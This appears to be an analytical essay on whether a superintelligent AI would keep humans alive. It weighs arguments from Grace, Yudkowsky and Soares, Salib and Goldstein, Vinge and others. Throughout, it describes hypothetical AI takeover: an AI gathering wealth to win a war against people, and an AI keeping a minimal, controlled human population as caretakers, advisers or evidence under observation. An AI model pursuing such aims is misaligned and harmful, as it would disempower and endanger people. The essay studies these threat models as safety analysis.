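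A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, an online post about the article, asks whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply is based partly on "cost disease". As factories became more productive during the twentieth century, manufactured goods became cheaper and took up a smaller share of the economy, leaving a larger share for work whose productivity grew more slowly. Jobs that still needed people might gain a larger share in the same way. But Restrepo's model suggests this would stop once machines could do those jobs at a reasonable cost.

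Rights could also help an AI gather the wealth it needs to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine these rights with duties, and deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. They think rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway. But if developers could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, there might have been no war.

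### Why people do not trade with ants

Some people expect a superintelligence to be no more interested in trading with us than we are in trading with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't refuse to trade with ants because they are useless. Ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls and chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around 3 dollars' worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for 5 dollars a day.

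People don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what work they want done or what they would pay. Even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey for leaving the kitchen, would be better for both the ants and the householder than poison. An AI could talk to people, so Grace thinks we should not expect to be as useless to it as ants are to us.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a large gap in power rules out trade, but it is less help in judging how long trade would last. Ants can get into places that people can't, but Grace concedes that an AI may eventually have machines that can do everything people do. If engineers built a cheap robot the size of an ant, a householder would have no reason to hire ants either. She might still pay them to leave the kitchen, but no more than poison would cost. Similarly, an AI might pay people to stay out of its way as long as removing them cost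 more.

### Things that only people might supply

Even if machines can replace people's labour, people may have some other quality that machines can't replace. Yudkowsky and Soares test claims of this kind by asking what the AI wants and whether people are the most efficient way for it to get more of that. Their main example, in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, is an AI that loves symmetry. Although people have symmetrical bodies and make many wheels, this AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if only people would do, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

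They compare this with egg farming. Nobody has found a better way to produce eggs than keeping hens, and factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Breeders have also changed chickens to suit their purposes, and some birds now grow so much breast meat that they cannot walk. The species has survived because it is irreplaceable, but that has not given individual birds a good life.

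People are least likely to pass the test if the AI pushes each of its preferences as far as it can. An AI that was content with one good example of everything might keep a human society even though other things interested it more, just as a museum displays a variety of objects instead of filling its rooms with copies of the one that attracts the most visitors per square metre.

*Varied perspectives.* Some people argue that an AI would benefit from advisers who think differently from it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, that the AI could design minds that are more varied than people and use less energy. But if the AI has a blind spot, the minds it designs may share it. A reader of Smith's essay similarly suggests that in science, AIs trained on papers by other AIs could keep repeating the same errors, and that people would be a safeguard because they make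 different ones. An AI would therefore have a good reason to consult people while it still doubted its own judgement. It might need only a few thousand of them, and it would lose interest if their advice stopped improving its decisions.

*Interest to a curious AI.* The AI company xAI, founded by Elon Musk, hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people because they are interesting and discover truths. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has similarly suggested that an AI that liked simple explanations would love people, who are good at finding them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could collect truths far faster without people, for instance by doing endless arithmetic. If it preferred the kinds of truth that people tend to discover, it could find more efficient ways to produce them than keeping people around to talk. Their reply is convincing if the AI wants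 as many truths as possible, but less so if it is curious about people in particular. An AI with that curiosity, however, might want to experiment on them.

Vernor Vinge's idea is that people could serve as a backup because they would eventually rebuild the machines. Its one strength is that people and machines fail for different reasons. A solar storm that burnt out electronics everywhere would leave human bodies unharmed. But an AI that wanted to count sand would benefit only if the survivors built another AI that wanted to count sand, and they would have good reason not to.

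Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that destroys every machine but spares people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the survivors would restore the AI's goals. Keeping people would then be worth a ten-millionth of everything the AI hoped to achieve, a hundred times more than the billionth it might give up to keep them alive. But if the AI had also buried shielded robots that would survive 99.9 per cent of such disasters, people would add only a ten-billionth, less than the AI might give up to keep them.

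A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI might keep people as caretakers, ready to repair its machines after a solar storm or a widespread breakdown. The writer thinks this is unlikely, because an AI could design something better, but sees it as the only realistic way for people to survive an AI that pursued a single goal. The AI would keep as few people as possible and control whether they had children. It might also keep them happy so that they would want to save the system that looked after them.

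Keeping people as caretakers would be a partial exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that happy people are almost never the most efficient solution, though these people would not be free. The plan also conflicts with itself, because the AI would want caretakers who could improvise in an unforeseen disaster but would raise them never to question how they lived. A. Nobody recognises this difficulty and warns that too much control could make the caretakers useless in an emergency.

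A superintelligence might keep people as evidence of how it came to exist. Of the suggested reasons for keeping people, this is the hardest to dismiss by pointing to a more efficient substitute, because an AI that destroyed the original evidence could not make it again. It could simulate any number of imaginary people, but it could check the simulations only against real ones. If it didn't yet know what questions it would have in a thousand years, it would have reason to keep the evidence intact.

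A superintelligence might still settle for records. If it scanned the elderly composer's brain and stored her letters, recordings and unfinished opera, it might learn all it wanted about her without keeping her alive. It would learn more from a living society than from scans, since it could watch how people responded to new events. But it would need only enough people for that society to function, and they would live under its observation. It would have no reason to give the composer her whisky except to observe how she responded.
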